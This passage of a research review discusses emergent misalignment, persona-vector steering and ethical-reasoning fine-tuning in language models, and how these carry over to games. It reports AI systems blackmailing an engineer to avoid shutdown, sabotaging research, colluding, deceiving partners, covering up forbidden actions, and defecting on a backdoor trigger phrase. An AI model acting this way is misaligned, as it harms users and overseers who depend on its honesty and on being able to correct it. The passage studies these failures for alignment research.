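Several experiments that Betley and colleagues review support this. Adding or subtracting persona vectors, the trait directions that Sun and Zhang used in games, changes how misaligned a fine-tuned model becomes. Another group found a "misalignment direction" and reduced the bad behaviour by removing that direction from the activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used sparse autoencoders to identify a "toxic persona" feature that grew stronger during training on insecure code and was then active on requests unrelated to code.

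Fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice also pushes models toward the same misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a model on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports. Between 27% and 35% of the copies' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The researchers then paired 50 misaligned answers from the medical copy with good answers and measured how fine-tuning had changed the relative probability of each pair. The bad answer became relatively more likely in all 50 pairs for the finance copy and in 49 for the sports copy, nearly the same result as for the medical copy. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, but the test measured only outputs, so it doesn't show where in the network that mechanism would be.

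The steering results are stronger evidence because changing the direction changed the behaviour. They show that the direction controls misaligned answers, but they don't show that the model represents malice toward a particular person. The same limitation applies to the cooperation directions.

### From bad character to betrayal

In most of these studies, the misalignment appears in a model's answers to questions. The nearest thing to a game in Betley and colleagues' article is the Machiavelli benchmark, a set of text adventures in which a model chooses what a character does. Models fine-tuned on insecure code broke ethical norms there markedly more often than the control models did. They were also more likely to deceive in other tests. But the other characters in a text adventure follow a script, so a model cannot win a partner's trust through its own play and then exploit it.

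Other studies go in the opposite direction, from games to character. Singh trained a model on the Prisoner's Dilemma and examined its activations on moral scenarios. Chang and colleagues had models play social dilemmas and then gave them trait questionnaires. Neither study shows how a model with a bad character would play.

There are reasons to expect a misaligned model to defect more. Sun and Zhang showed with their altruism vector that a trait learned in one setting can affect choices in a game. If training on insecure code weakens altruism or strengthens a malicious persona, the model should keep more for itself and may lie more readily about its next move.

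Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse harmful behaviour that does not pursue a goal, so it may not produce patient betrayal. A model that made malicious moves a fifth of the time would probably lose its partner's trust long before it could benefit from a well-timed betrayal. Malicious answers to questions also may not predict a model's moves, since Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector sometimes changed a model's words and choices in opposite directions.

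Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce a model that is misaligned only when a particular word appears in the user's message. If the trigger were a phrase such as "final round", the model might cooperate until that phrase appeared and then defect. The transcript would look like a long-planned betrayal, even though the model had not planned it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma would not be enough to test all this. Defecting both benefits the player and hurts the partner, so a selfish model and a malicious one would make the same move. A second game could separate them by letting the model choose either 3 points for each player or 2 points for itself and 0 for its partner. A selfish model would choose the first option, and a malicious one would choose the second.

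The format of the answers would also matter. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when they asked for answers in a format similar to the training data, such as Python code. A test that allowed only "A" or "B" might therefore miss an effect that would appear in longer answers. Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code that the user had requested, and these models would be natural controls.

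### Training on ethical advice

Unrelated training can also improve behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in invented workplace dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. The other two tested whether the model would sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

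Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing barely reduced misconduct. Training worked much better when the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. It worked just as well when the assistant faced no temptation and only advised a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across the three tests.

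| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 22% |
| **Resisting temptation** | 30 million | 15% |
| **Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning** | 30 million | 3% |
| **The same, with more examples** | 85 million | 1% |
| **Advice to users about ethical dilemmas** | 3 million | 1% |

The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and most of the improvement depended on this step. Training on advice about the same subject without the rewriting left the misconduct rate at 19%, hardly better than with no training.

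In a separate set of automated audits, training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. That score is better evidence of a general change than the low rates in the table, because the researchers had compared many datasets on the same three tests.

Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories did not mention blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. This result supports the main finding of *Alignment Pretraining*, using a stronger model and a test in which the model had to act rather than choose between two written options. The evidence is behavioural, because Kutasov and colleagues did not examine the models' activations.

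The improvements also lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating earns a reward. Training each player on its own payoff would be a much harder test.

### How well alignment training generalises

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written seven months later by another team at Anthropic, is less encouraging. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post also mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

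The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation, as thousands of examples of resisting temptation did little to help with even very similar temptations. They succeeded with only a few of the many kinds of data they tried, and "often" allows for such exceptions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe more exceptions in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods against ten known failures, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations.

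The reasons given for actions in training data seem to affect how both harmful and good behaviour generalise. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o malicious when nothing explained the flaws, but not when the user had asked for them. Training on examples of resisting temptation improved Claude's behaviour far more when the examples explained why. An action alone is consistent with many characters. For example, an assistant that declines to blackmail someone might be honest or might have recognised a test, and only an explanation distinguishes the two. This is a plausible account of why some training generalises, but nobody has confirmed it by looking inside the models.

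Training may also teach a model to behave well mainly when it plays one character. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a different name. Games often assign other identities, such as France in Diplomacy or the leader of a nuclear power, which might weaken the effect of training in the same way.

Released models provide some indirect evidence, because Anthropic has used these methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the two Claude 4.6 models. It also cooperated much less than Sonnet 4.6 in the last round of Affonso's games. Ethical training could have caused this difference, but the two models differ in many other ways.

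The same training did not stop Claude Opus 4.6 from planning and making false announcements in the Diner's Dilemma. The ethical training may not have carried over to that game, or the model may have treated a false announcement as a legitimate move because announcements were not binding. To separate these explanations, researchers could test the same model before and after the training on advice, both in games where everyone knows announcements are non-binding and in games where the partner has good reason to rely on them.

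The effects of training on the game itself may not last either. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B not to collude in an eight-player game. The training at first cut collusion from 77% to as little as 36%. When collusion was easy to achieve, it rose again within three rounds, without further training, as the players saw it succeed.
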